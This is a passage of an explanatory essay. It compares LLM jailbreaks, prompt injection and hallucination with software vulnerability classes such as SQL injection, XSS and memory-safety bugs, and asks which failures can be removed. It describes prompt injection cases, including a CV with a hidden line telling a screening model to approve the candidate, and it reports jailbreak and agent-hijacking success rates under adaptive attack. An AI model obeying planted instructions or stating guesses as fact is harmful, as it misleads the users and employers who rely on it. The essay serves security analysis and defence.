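# Which AI failures are likely to be engineered away and which will persist

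## The three AI failures and what it means to engineer one away

Three failures of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are common enough to have names. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce something that its developer trained it to refuse. In prompt injection, a model follows instructions that a stranger has planted in the text it is working on. In a hallucination, a model states a plausible falsehood as fact. Developers have worked on all three for years. Software engineers have dealt with security vulnerabilities for much longer. They have made some kinds nearly impossible to write, but other kinds keep appearing decades after the fix became common knowledge. People deciding whether to let a model read their mail or screen their job applicants have reason to care which AI failures will nearly disappear and which will persist.

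### One stream of tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the sequence, and runs the model again. A three-hundred-word reply takes a few hundred rounds. The choice of token is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers.

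The model's only input is that one sequence. When a company builds an assistant, its software combines the company's instructions (the system prompt), the user's question, and whatever else the task needs, such as a web page or a PDF. An agent, meaning a language model that acts through tools such as a browser or a mailbox, keeps lengthening the sequence as it works, because each tool's output is added to it. Developers mark which part came from whom, but the marks are tokens too, and the model has only learned to give them weight. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST (2025), traces many of the security vulnerabilities in these applications to the lack of separate channels for instructions and data.

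Training happens in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous amount of text, and can then continue almost any document. In post-training, developers show it examples of good answers and then adjust it towards the answers that human judges prefer. This teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Training makes refusal very probable after certain requests, but it doesn't install a rule, so there is still some chance that the model will comply.

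*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much unsafe behaviour training can leave behind. The paper tested Llama 2, a small open model from 2023, on 50 plainly worded harmful requests that used no tricks. In the basic test, the model gave no harmful answers. When each request was repeated 100 times at ordinary settings, a grading model judged that half of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. That figure is approximate, because some outputs were incoherent or off topic and nobody had checked the grader's accuracy. Llama 2 is also a weak, old model. The paper interprets the result as a sign that training had made the unsafe behaviour unlikely but not impossible.

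### Jailbreak, prompt injection, hallucination

Suppose a school buys a homework helper whose developer has trained it to refuse to write finished essays. A pupil who finds a wording that gets it to write one has jailbroken it. The cases that worry developers involve weapons or malware, but there too the user is the attacker and gets past the developer's restriction.

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user or developer. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score CVs against the requirements of a job. One candidate's CV contains a hidden line telling the model to approve the candidate for interview. The injection works if the model does so. This is indirect injection, because the candidate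 never uses the recruiter's system and the instruction arrives in a document. It could also arrive in a web page, an email or a tool's output. In direct injection, the untrusted source is the person typing. For example, a customer might get an airline's booking assistant to write limericks by entering text that the model mistakes for new instructions from the airline.

The border between the first two failures is untidy. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, treat jailbreaking as something that can be a kind of prompt injection or the goal of one, and add that injection also covers theft of data and misuse of tools. A workable test is to ask whose wishes the attack overrides. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, draw the line there: in a jailbreak the user works against the designer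 of the model, and in an injection a third party works against the user. (Direct injection fits this badly, which is one reason why people argue about the words.)

A model can get better at resisting strangers' instructions without getting better at refusing its user's own bad requests. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released that September, the model matched or beat its predecessor, Opus 5, on every prompt injection test the company reported. But it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared when tested as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic adds in production.

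A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model gives as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of first author Adam Tauman Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Nobody had tricked the model. Spelling follows patterns, so a model stops misspelling once it has seen enough text, but nothing about a person predicts their date of birth. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, compares this to sorting photographs of pets. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs, but if the labels are the pets' birthdays, it will keep making mistakes however good it gets. Post-training could teach the model to decline to answer when it is not confident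 enough, which researchers call abstention. But most of the tests developers use to rank their models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than abstaining.

Jailbreaks and injections involve an attacker, and hallucination usually doesn't, although someone can plant a false document for a model to repeat. A failure rate therefore means something different when there is an attacker. If a model gets 2% of its users' questions wrong, about 2% of the answers they receive are wrong. But if 2% of attacks work, an attacker can search for the ones that work and use them repeatedly. Attackers can also study a fix and rephrase their prompts to get around it, which doesn't happen with ordinary hallucination.

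### Fixing an instance and removing a class

Say the recruiter discovers the doctored CV and adds a filter that rejects any document containing that sentence. This fixes one instance of the failure, but the next candidate words the sentence differently. David C warns against relying on such filters because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack.

SQL injection is an older vulnerability in which an attacker types database commands into, for example, the name field of a web form, and the database runs them. Programmers could try to filter out suspicious words here too, but the remedy that worked was the parameterised query. The program sends the command and the user's data separately, so the database cannot interpret the data as a command, whatever it contains. This prevents every attack of this kind, including those nobody has thought of yet. A failure class is a set of failures that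 share one root cause, and an engineer removes the class by removing that cause.

A familiar name such as "hallucination" may therefore cover more than one class of failure. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. They attribute letter-counting errors to a model that represents the task poorly, and birthday errors to facts that have no pattern to learn. A better model might eliminate the first kind of error completely but do little about the second.

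Three verdicts on a failure class are possible, and the recruiter can illustrate all of them:

- **Removed:** the class can no longer arise in a given setting unless someone deliberately bypasses the safeguards. If the firm's model sees only numbers from a form (years of experience, exam marks), no candidate can slip it a sentence. The failure comes back only if someone at the firm starts pasting in cover letters.
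- **Contained:** the failure still occurs, but something outside the faulty part bounds the harm. The model reads whole CVs and is sometimes fooled, but all it can do is sort the pile, and a person reads every CV before inviting anyone.
- **Persistent:** the failure still occurs at a rate that matters although defences are known and in use. The model sends out the invitations itself, the firm relies on the model's training to resist hidden instructions, and every so often one gets through.

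The model could be the same in all three cases. Each verdict therefore depends on the setting, and a claim to have "solved" a failure means little unless we know which setting it covers. The setting might be one company's code, one deployment of one model, or all the software in the world, where old programs keep running for years after new ones have adopted the fix. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang similarly point out that text that is harmless in a sealed-off chatbot can be dangerous in an agent with permission to write to a database.

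Containment often depends on a security boundary, a rule that ordinary software or hardware enforces regardless of the input. For example, a mail program can block messages to addresses outside the company, whether or not the model has been fooled.

### How often an attack works

"A rate that matters" is deliberately loose, but it does require a rate, usually the attack success rate. People use that name for two very different quantities, either the share of attempts that work or the share of scenarios in which an attack works within a stated number of attempts.

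If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. In Nguyen and colleagues' example, $p = 0.01$, so one attempt gives the attacker a 1% chance and 90 attempts give about 60%, even though the attack hasn't improved.

Real scenarios vary in difficulty, so actual success rates rise more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula predicts. The security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, against strong prompt injections. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts about 38% for ten attempts, which is close, but over 99% for a hundred, which is far too high. Presumably attacks succeed early in some scenarios and take a very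 large number of attempts in others. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports the same flattening in a test of five malicious tasks, where making 25 attempts instead of one raised average success from 57% to 80%. If the five tasks had been equally easy, 25 attempts would have made success almost certain.

The number of attempts depends partly on the setting. A job applicant sends in one CV, but someone who plants text on web pages for AI agents to read can easily try thousands of versions, and the single-attempt figure is nearly useless in that case.

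A jailbreak's success rate also depends on how success is judged. Nguyen and colleagues scored one family of jailbreaks at 96.0% when they checked only whether replies lacked stock refusal phrases, and at 2.7% when a model graded whether replies were specific and convincing answers. Of 50 final replies they read from one target model, 31 merely restated the request in English. This case is extreme, but it is a reason to check how replies were judged before relying on a success rate. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which tested Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with hundreds of thousands of attempts covering 7,826 harmful aims, was more careful and put every apparent success through a second, independent judgement.

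The attacker's skill also matters. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and changes the attack until it works. Nasr and colleagues argue that only tests against such attackers, with plenty of computing power, can support a claim that a defence is robust. They take this standard from cryptography, where designers assume that the enemy knows the design. Encryption holds because breaking it would take more computation than anyone has. In their view, a defence that can be broken with a day of computation on rented processors is not secure in that sense.

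CAISI staff and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute measured how much it helps attackers to adapt their attacks to a particular model. They tested agents built on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The team then developed new attacks against that model and tried them on tasks they had held back, where the best attack succeeded 81% of the time. The model is long out of date, and neither figure describes a current one, but the gap shows how much adaptation can help, because only the attacks had changed.

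### What the evidence can establish

One successful attack in an experiment disproves the claim that a defence always holds, but a thousand failed attacks show only that those attackers did not break it with the budget they had. Measurements of released models show how often a failure currently occurs on the questions the testers chose, and they go out of date within months.

A mathematical proof reaches further, since it covers every system that meets its assumptions, including systems that nobody has built, but it doesn't cover systems that fail to meet them. Kalai and colleagues prove that models fresh from pretraining must make certain errors. This is compatible with OpenAI's view that hallucinations are not inevitable, since a finished model can abstain. Expert forecasts, such as the National Cyber Security Centre's doubt that prompt injection will ever be completely fixed, can take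 in considerations that no proof or experiment covers. They deserve about as much trust as similar forecasts have earned in the past.

The remaining method is to forecast from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one that their outcomes can inform a prediction. Someone planning a kitchen renovation can add up the hours for each job, or can ask how long the neighbours' renovations took. Asking the neighbours usually gives a longer and better estimate, because their times include delays that nobody plans for. For the AI failures, the reference class is old software vulnerabilities, and the relevant record is which ones engineers removed, how long it took, and what the removal required. That record gives a starting estimate and some idea of what to look for, though people can reasonably disagree about which past cases are similar enough to count.

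## Software vulnerabilities that languages and frameworks removed

Engineers have nearly eliminated memory-safety bugs, SQL injection and cross-site scripting where a language or framework made these vulnerabilities hard to introduce. Much of the evidence comes from Google, which did the work and also counted the results, so its numbers need some checking.

### What goes wrong

A running program keeps its data in memory, which is like a long row of numbered boxes. Suppose a program sets aside eight boxes for a user's name, and the ninth records whether the user is an administrator. Someone then enters a nine-letter name. C and C++, the languages of most operating systems and browsers, don't automatically check that the name fits. The ninth letter goes into the ninth box, and the program may now treat this person as an administrator. This is a buffer overflow. In a use-after-free bug, one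 part of a program releases some boxes for reuse, but another part still has their numbers and later reads or changes whatever they then contain. Both are memory-safety bugs, and at worst they let an attacker run any code on the victim's machine.

SQL injection is possible when a program builds a command in the database language SQL by joining pieces of text. A shop's website might add whatever a visitor typed to the words "find the orders of customer". If the visitor typed some SQL as well as a customer number, the database may return everybody's orders.

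In cross-site scripting (XSS), a stranger's text ends up in a web page, which can contain both words for the browser to display and code for it to run. A forum that pastes comments straight into its pages also pastes in any code they contain. That code runs in the browser of everyone who opens the page, and it can read or change the data of anyone who is logged in.

### Why careful programmers keep making these mistakes

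Christoph Kern's *Safe Coding* (2025), a technical report from Google, traces all three to one cause, the use of operations that are safe only if a certain condition holds when they run. Kern calls these operations risky and the condition their safety precondition. For example, writing the ninth letter of a name is safe only if there is a ninth box that belongs to the name, and running a database command is safe only if no stranger wrote any part of it.

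Whether the precondition holds can depend on distant code. Kern's earlier article, *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (2024), describes a developer who finds that a large C++ program never releases some of its memory and adds a line to release it. Code elsewhere, which the developer didn't change and may never have seen, still uses that memory later, so the fix creates a use-after-free bug.

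Preconditions also spread from a function to its callers. A helper function that builds a database command from a search term is safe only if the search term is safe. Any function that passes text to the helper has the same precondition, and so do that function's callers. In a program with a few hundred such places, somebody has to trace every piece of text back to where it entered.

A compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, can remove even an explicit check. Kern shows a short C function that adds two numbers to find a position in a list, then checks that the position isn't negative. The check is needed because a sum too large for the computer's number format usually wraps round to a negative number. But the C standard allows compilers to assume that this never happens, so the widely used compiler GCC removed the check as redundant, and the resulting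 program read memory far outside the list.

Neither training programmers to be careful nor looking for bugs afterwards eliminated these vulnerabilities. *Secure by Design* (Rebert and Kern, 2024) reports that thousands of places where an injection bug could occur at Google led to hundreds of actual bugs. It also describes a serious flaw in the software that decodes WebP images, which attackers knew about before the developers did. Fuzzing, which tests software with automatically generated inputs, had exercised 97.55% of the code in the relevant file without finding the flaw.

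### Moving the check into the compiler

Kern's remedy is to move risky operations out of ordinary code and into small modules called safe abstractions. Each module's author has to make sure that the precondition holds however other code uses the module. This is easy for a list, because the module can store the list's length and check every requested position against it. A position outside the list produces an error, which can still crash the program but prevents an attacker from reaching the neighbouring memory.

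Database commands are harder, because nothing in a piece of text records who wrote it. Once a program has joined a developer's words to a visitor's, the result is just a row of characters. Google's solution uses types. A type is a category that a programming language assigns to a value, such as "number" or "text", and the compiler rejects a program that uses a value of the wrong type. Google's engineers added a type called TrustedSqlString, which works like this:

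1. The module offers only a few ways of creating a TrustedSqlString. They accept text that a developer typed into the program's source code, and they don't accept text that arrives while the program is running.
2. Code can extend a TrustedSqlString, but again only with text from the source code.
3. The function that sends commands to the database accepts a TrustedSqlString and rejects ordinary text. Anything the visitor typed has to travel separately, as a value to fill a gap in the command. This is the parameterised query, now compulsory.
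4. An automatic check stops developers from calling the original, unprotected database function. Anyone who thinks they need it has to ask a team of experts for an exception.

In simplified form, a developer can write this:

```
command = "find orders where customer = ?"
run(command, visitor_text)
```

But the compiler will reject this:

```
command = "find orders where customer = " + visitor_text
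run(command)
```

A short induction shows why this works. A new TrustedSqlString contains only developers' text, and the module's only way to change it is to add more developers' text. So every TrustedSqlString in the program contains only developers' text, however many steps went into building it. Nobody has to trace strings through the rest of the program, because the compiler checks the types every time it compiles the code.

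One known loophole is that a programmer could include in the source code a table of all the letters and symbols, where each counts as trusted text, and use it to rebuild a visitor's input one character at a time. The compiler would accept the result, and SQL injection would be possible again. Kern considers this a minor problem at Google because the code would be "sufficiently obviously inappropriate" that no well-meaning developer would write it. That seems right, since the type is meant to catch colleagues' mistakes and the attacker is a visitor who can't edit the program. The type wouldn't protect a service that runs code written by strangers, and Kern doesn't propose it for that use. Some languages leave other gaps. Java, for example, has a feature that lets code alter a module's private data.

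To prevent cross-site scripting (XSS), Google uses a similar type for web-page text and uses templates that automatically convert untrusted text into a form that the browser displays but does not run.

Rebert and Kern found that too many risky operations stayed in the code when a style guide merely recommended the safe version. Developers also requested many exceptions that were unnecessary or wrong, until expert review became mandatory. Even so, a small team is enough to maintain the libraries and checks for thousands of developers.

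### Results on Google's web applications

According to Rebert and Kern, an application like Gmail often had a few dozen XSS vulnerabilities a year before 2012. Kern reports that hundreds of applications built on the new frameworks have together averaged less than one XSS report a year over the past several years. Google Photos, which used such a framework from the start, has never had one. The hundreds of applications that use the safe database interfaces have had no reported SQL injection vulnerabilities for more than a decade.

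These figures count only reported vulnerabilities, and only in code that uses the frameworks. Kern's 2024 article gave a slightly higher XSS figure, in the low single digits, and attributed some of the remaining risk to old components that Google had exempted from the new rules. Still, the drop is far too large to explain by researchers losing interest, and the attacks are not obsolete, since both classes still rank near the top of industry-wide lists of dangerous weaknesses. "Removed" is a fair description of SQL injection in these applications, and very nearly fair for XSS.

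### Decades of partial defences for memory

Memory-safety bugs have a much longer history. Rebert and Kern date the earliest report to 1972. Since the late 1990s, most of the effort has gone into making the bugs harder to exploit, and three of the resulting defences are now standard:

- **Stack canaries.** The compiler puts a secret value between a function's data and the address that tells the program where to continue afterwards. An overflow that runs through to the address also changes the secret value. The program checks the value before using the address, and stops if it has changed.
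- **Non-executable memory.** The processor refuses to run anything stored in the areas meant for data, so an attacker can't simply send in code and have it run.
- **Address randomisation.** The system loads the parts of a program at unpredictable positions, so the attacker doesn't know where anything is.

Attackers found ways round each of these defences. When they could no longer run their own code, they assembled attacks from fragments of the program's own code. When randomisation hid where those fragments were in memory, they looked for another bug that would reveal an address. An attacker who only wants to change the stored value that marks a user as an administrator may not need to run any code at all. In *SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (2013), Szekeres, Payer and colleagues reviewed the defences then in use and concluded that attackers could defeat all of them. At hacking competitions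 in 2012, contestants broke into Chrome, one of the most secure browsers, four times.

*SoK: On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations*, a later review by Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert, finds that the same cycle continues. Defences tend to rely on assumptions about what an attacker can do or what else is running, and they fail when those assumptions are wrong. Researchers took over a decade to show that randomising code was not enough by itself to stop attacks that reuse a program's own code.

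These defences still help. A well-designed one forces an attacker to find a second bug or invent a new technique, and Rebert and Kern point out that new techniques are much rarer than bugs. *Do we still need canaries in the coal mine?* (2024) notes that canaries are still widely used. But such defences leave the bug in the program and usually slow the program down by a few percent. In 2024, Rebert and Kern still attributed about 70% of severe vulnerabilities in large C and C++ programs to memory-safety bugs.

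Memory-safe languages prevent these bugs from arising. Checking positions in a list takes little time, but use-after-free is harder to prevent because, when a program releases memory, there is no quick way to tell whether another part still refers to it. Java and Go solve this with garbage collection, in which the language, rather than the programmer, periodically finds and frees memory that nothing can reach. This slows the program while it runs. Rust, a newer language that competes with C++ for low-level work, requires programmers to structure their code so that the compiler can prove that no reference outlives the memory it points to. This takes more work at the start but barely slows the finished program. Rust still allows risky operations inside blocks that the programmer must mark `unsafe`.

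### Rust in Android

Around 2019, the team behind Android, Google's operating system for phones, began to favour memory-safe languages for new code. It left most of the old C and C++ in place. Google (2022), Google (2024) and Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, give these figures:

| Year | Memory-safety bugs as a share of Android's vulnerabilities | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% | 223 |
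| 2022 | 36% | 85 |
| 2024 | 24% | 36 (projected from 27 by September) |
| 2025 | below 20% | not given |

The number of memory-safety bugs is more informative than their share, because the share also falls when other kinds of bug become more common. Going by these figures, reports of other kinds did rise at first, from about 70 in 2019 to about 150 in 2022. Android users were therefore getting only somewhat fewer security fixes, but the bugs being fixed were milder. In 2022 memory-safety bugs were 36% of the vulnerabilities but 86% of the critical ones.

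Changes other than the languages could also explain the decline. During those years, Android's engineers introduced better testing tools and a hardened memory allocator (the component that hands out memory to programs). Google acknowledged in its 2022 post that correlation needn't mean causation, but argued that other projects had adopted the same tools without seeing a similar shift. Although this isn't a controlled experiment, it is decent evidence that the languages mattered, particularly as the decline has continued for six years and closely followed the language of the new code.

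### Why the old code could stay

The number fell this far even though most of Android was still in C and C++, because vulnerabilities are concentrated in recent code. People gradually find and fix the ones in old code, so that code improves as long as nobody adds new vulnerabilities to it.

Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, measured how quickly this happens. They collected 5,914 vulnerabilities from 11 open-source projects, including Linux and Firefox, and estimated the time from the change that introduced each one to the change that fixed it. The average was 1,501 days, or about four years. The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, which means that the share still in the code after a time $t$ is

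$$e^{-t/\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the average lifetime. Half are gone after about 1,041 days. After five years about 30% remain, so code of that age should have 3.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. With an average lifetime of 2.5 years, which Google considers typical of its own projects, the factor is 7.4.

Suppose developers add $r$ new vulnerabilities a year. The number in the code, $N$, then changes at the rate

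$$\frac{dN}{dt} = r - \frac{N}{\lambda}$$

and settles at $r\lambda$, where people fix them as fast as others add them. Finding bugs a little faster lowers that level a little. Stopping the supply sends it towards zero, and with Google's figure for $\lambda$, only about 14% would be left after five years. In practice the supply shrinks gradually. Google simulated a program that doubles in size every six years and takes ten years to move its new code to safe languages. Vulnerabilities dropped sharply by the end, even though the total amount of unsafe code had grown.

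"Decay" is slightly misleading, since a vulnerability goes away only when someone fixes it or rewrites the code around it. Vulnerabilities lasted about two years on average in Chromium, the basis of the Chrome browser, and nearly nine in the network tool Tcpdump, so the benefit would take much longer to reach a project that few people work on. The study also can't count undiscovered vulnerabilities, and the exponential curve fits badly for the few oldest vulnerabilities in the data.

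But Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that the vulnerabilities people fixed were getting older, by about 43 days each year. They think the more likely explanation is that developers were adding vulnerabilities at least as fast as they fixed them. If developers had been clearing a backlog and adding few new bugs, the shape of the distribution should have changed, and it hadn't. The spread of modern fuzzing around 2016 also had no noticeable effect on how long vulnerabilities lasted in Linux. Both results fit Google's argument that searching for bugs doesn't get rid of a class of bugs while programmers are still adding more of them.

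### One near-miss in five million lines

Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in its C and C++ code.

The 0.2 comes from a single bug in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust. In 2025, Android's engineers found a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a component that decodes images. According to The Hacker News (2025), the bug had a severity score of 8.1 out of 10 and could have let an attacker run code remotely. Google fixed it before any public release. Rust had not prevented the bug, but one of the partial defences, Android's hardened allocator, would have stopped attackers from exploiting it. The allocator surrounds large pieces of memory with forbidden zones, and an overflow that reaches one crashes the program.

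One bug is very little to base a rate on. The usual 95% confidence interval for a count of one runs from about 0.03 to 5.6, or 0.005 to 1.1 per million lines. But even 1.1 is about 900 times smaller than 1,000, so the small count hardly affects the comparison.

The figure for C and C++ is the more doubtful. Vander Stoep describes it only as historical. In a 2022 post, Google gave a similar figure of more than one vulnerability per thousand lines for "many" components, such as media, Bluetooth and contactless communication. Those components handle untrusted data and are frequent targets for attackers, so they may well be worse than average. The C++ that Google's engineers write with today's tools may also be better than the old code. And people have had longer to find bugs in the old code. If bugs in Rust code lasted as long as those that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured, people would have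 found fewer than 40% of them in two-year-old code.

Even if all these doubts are justified, Rust would still come out about 35 times better. That estimate starts with 1.1 as the Rust figure, raises it to 2.9 to allow for bugs not yet found, and cuts the C and C++ figure to a tenth, or 100. The thousandfold figure is therefore uncertain, but only a much larger error would make the advantage small.

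The CrabbyAVIF bug was in an `unsafe` block, where a programmer had deliberately opted out of some of the compiler's safety checks. Such blocks make up about 4% of Android's Rust code, or 200,000 lines. At the historical rate for C and C++, they would contain about 200 vulnerabilities, but Google has found one. Vander Stoep suggests that the rate is lower partly because `unsafe` leaves most of Rust's checks on and reviewers look at those blocks more closely.

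But mixing languages can cause new problems, and a phone with only some of its code in Rust does not have Rust's guarantees throughout. Jacobs and colleagues describe an experiment by other researchers in which rewriting parts of a C or C++ program in Rust opened a gap in a defence that restricts where the program can jump to. An attacker could use a bug in the remaining C or C++ to overwrite an address belonging to the Rust code, and so get past both the defence and Rust's own protections.

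### Format strings

Format-string bugs, a smaller class, have almost disappeared without a change of language. C programs often print text using a template such as "Hello, %s", in which `%s` marks a gap for a value. The bug occurs when a programmer uses a visitor's text as the template, because any gap markers in that text can make the program disclose or overwrite its own memory. Programmers prevent it by writing the template in the source code and supplying the visitor's text as a value, much as in a parameterised query.

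*Security Trend Analysis with CVE Topic Models* (Neuhaus and Zimmermann, 2010) used software to sort the descriptions of 39,393 publicly recorded vulnerabilities by subject. By the end of 2009, format-string bugs were "in steep decline", while SQL injection and XSS were still rising. One likely reason for the decline is that format-string bugs are unusually easy to detect. A correct template is nearly always fixed text in the line that does the printing, so a compiler or reviewer can spot a bad one without looking at the rest of the program.

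C still permits the mistake, though, and it still turns up. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* listing has only 556 format-string vulnerabilities, but one dates from October 2026. It is in Junos OS Evolved, which runs some of Juniper's network equipment, and could let a logged-in attacker take complete control of the device.

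## Software vulnerabilities that outlived their known fixes

Cross-site scripting and SQL injection have nearly disappeared from Google's web applications, but they still rank in the top two places in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, publishes this ranking every year. Cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send requests the visitor never intended, is third. Missing authorization, where a program never checks whether a user is allowed to do something, is fourth. The US cybersecurity agency CISA announced the list on 11 December 2025, and it appears to be the latest, since MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) showed no successor by late November 2026.

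Three days before CISA's announcement, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote that SQL injection was "now rarely seen in websites". By that account, the attacks peaked around 2010, and a decade of breaches led developers to adopt better defaults. This claim and CISA's measure different things, so they don't contradict each other.

### What the ranking counts

The ranking uses CVE records, the entries in a public catalogue that gives each reported vulnerability a number. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025), the 2025 edition covers 39,080 records published between June 2024 and June 2025. If a weakness is the cause of $n$ records with average severity $s$, its score is

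$$100 \times \frac{n - n_{\min}}{n_{\max} - n_{\min}} \times \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

where the minimum and maximum values come from the whole dataset. The number of people who use the software isn't in the formula. A bug in a plugin that runs on forty websites counts as much as an equally severe one in a program that runs on millions. A bug in a website that a company built for itself usually doesn't count at all, because the catalogue mostly covers software that other people install. So the ranking can't show how many websites are vulnerable, which is what David C was writing about.

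The number of records also depends on how hard people look for vulnerabilities. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports that records of cross-site scripting rose by over 3,000 in a year, and those of SQL injection by almost 1,000. Helme (2026), whose company sells a defence against scripting attacks, counted 7,303 scripting records in the 2025 data, so the increase was around 70%. Programmers probably didn't become that much more careless in a year. MITRE cites the general growth in records and gaps in the previous year's data that had left many records without a category.

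Much of the growth comes from a few organisations. The Stack cites an analysis by Jerry Gamblin of Cisco, which found that Patchstack, a WordPress plugin security firm, issued 7,007 of the 48,185 records published in 2025, more than any other organisation, including Microsoft and Google. Some records are also duplicates. In *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean?*, Jericho (2026) describes researchers who collect a separate CVE number for each near-identical copy of the same hobby program, and estimates that at least 4,000 of the year's records don't represent distinct vulnerabilities.

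MITRE also changed its method in 2025. Earlier editions sorted records into a simplified set of 130 categories, so a specific weakness often counted towards a broader one. The new edition uses the categories as reported. Out-of-bounds writes, a broad category that includes many buffer overflows, fell from second place to fifth, while narrower kinds of overflow entered the list separately. In Helme's figures, out-of-bounds writes plus stack and heap overflows total about 1,840 records, more than the 1,682 for request forgery. Request forgery therefore probably ranks third because of the new method. SQL injection has about twice as many records as either, so its rank depends less on the method.

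The next edition will be even harder to interpret. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports about 100,000 records for 2026 by mid-November, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI. The increase isn't limited to hobby software. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) found that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the earlier monthly record. If the number of SQL injection records also doubles, the reason may only be that AI is good at finding SQL injection.

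Counting the vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used gives a different order:

| Weakness | Rank in 2025 | Records, by Helme's count | Known exploited, by MITRE's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 1 | 7,303 | 7 |
| SQL injection | 2 | 3,758 | 4 |
| Cross-site request forgery | 3 | 1,682 | 0 |
| Missing authorization | 4 | 2,190 | 0 |
| Use-after-free | 7 | 642 | 14 |
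| Operating-system command injection | 9 | 748 | 20 |

By these figures, attackers are known to have used about one in 1,000 of the scripting and SQL injection vulnerabilities, but one in 37 of those that let them run operating-system commands. The figures are rough because Helme's counts don't exactly match MITRE's. Types of vulnerability with a count of zero may also still be attacked. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2026) notes that request forgery partly takes place outside the victim organisation's network, and that attacks on authorization can be hard to tell from ordinary use.

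### Fixes that developers can ignore

WordPress, the software behind about four in ten websites, has nearly eliminated these vulnerabilities from its core, which a central team maintains. They still appear by the thousand in plugins, which independent developers write to add features such as shops and contact forms. Patchstack's *State of WordPress Security In 2026* (2026) counts 11,334 new vulnerabilities in 2025. Of these, 91% were in plugins, nearly all the rest were in themes (which control a site's appearance), and six were in the core. Patchstack sells protection against plugin vulnerabilities and pays people to find them, so it has an incentive to find many. But researchers also have good reason to examine the core, since a serious bug there would affect every WordPress site.

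WordPress's core and its plugins use the same programming language and database, but they differ in who writes them and what the software lets those developers do. WordPress has offered a function for parameterised queries since 2007, but its ordinary query function still accepts any text. A plugin developer can therefore put a visitor's words directly into a database command and get a working plugin with no compiler error, whereas Google's developers get an error message if they try this.

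Request forgery also persists despite a known fix. When someone is logged in to a site, their browser can attach proof of the login to any request for that site, even one caused by another page. A malicious page might use this to change the email address on the visitor's account. Sites can prevent it by putting a secret value in their own forms and rejecting requests that lack it, because the malicious page can't read the value. Django, a Python framework for websites, checks for this value by default. WordPress supplies one, but each plugin developer must remember to include and check it. In the first half of 2025, Patchstack classed 19% of new WordPress vulnerabilities as request forgery, 34.7% as cross-site scripting and 7.2% as SQL injection. If the scripting share held for the whole year, WordPress software accounted for about half of the year's cross-site scripting records.

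Google could require its safe types because it employs the people who write its code. WordPress plugin developers have no common employer, and many have few users and little income from their work. The *2024 Annual WordPress Security Report* (2025) from Wordfence, another firm that sells WordPress security, found that 58% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 were in software with fewer than 10,000 active installations. About 35% of that year's vulnerabilities still had no fix in 2025.

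Even when a developer releases a fix, each site's owner has to install it. Of the ten vulnerabilities that attackers most often tried to exploit on Patchstack's customers in 2025, four dated from that year and six from 2023 or 2024. Some customers' sites were still running versions with the older vulnerabilities. SQL injection can be rare across websites and still common among the programs that people report because one large, well-maintained program protects millions of sites, while thousands of small programs each get their own records.

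According to *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026), 41.5% of the vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue of known attacks belong to types that have been in the Top 25 nearly every year since 2019. CISA attributes their survival to organisational culture and the slow adoption of safer methods, not to an unsolved technical problem. That explanation seems right for SQL injection but is less convincing for missing authorization.

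### Rules that only the business knows

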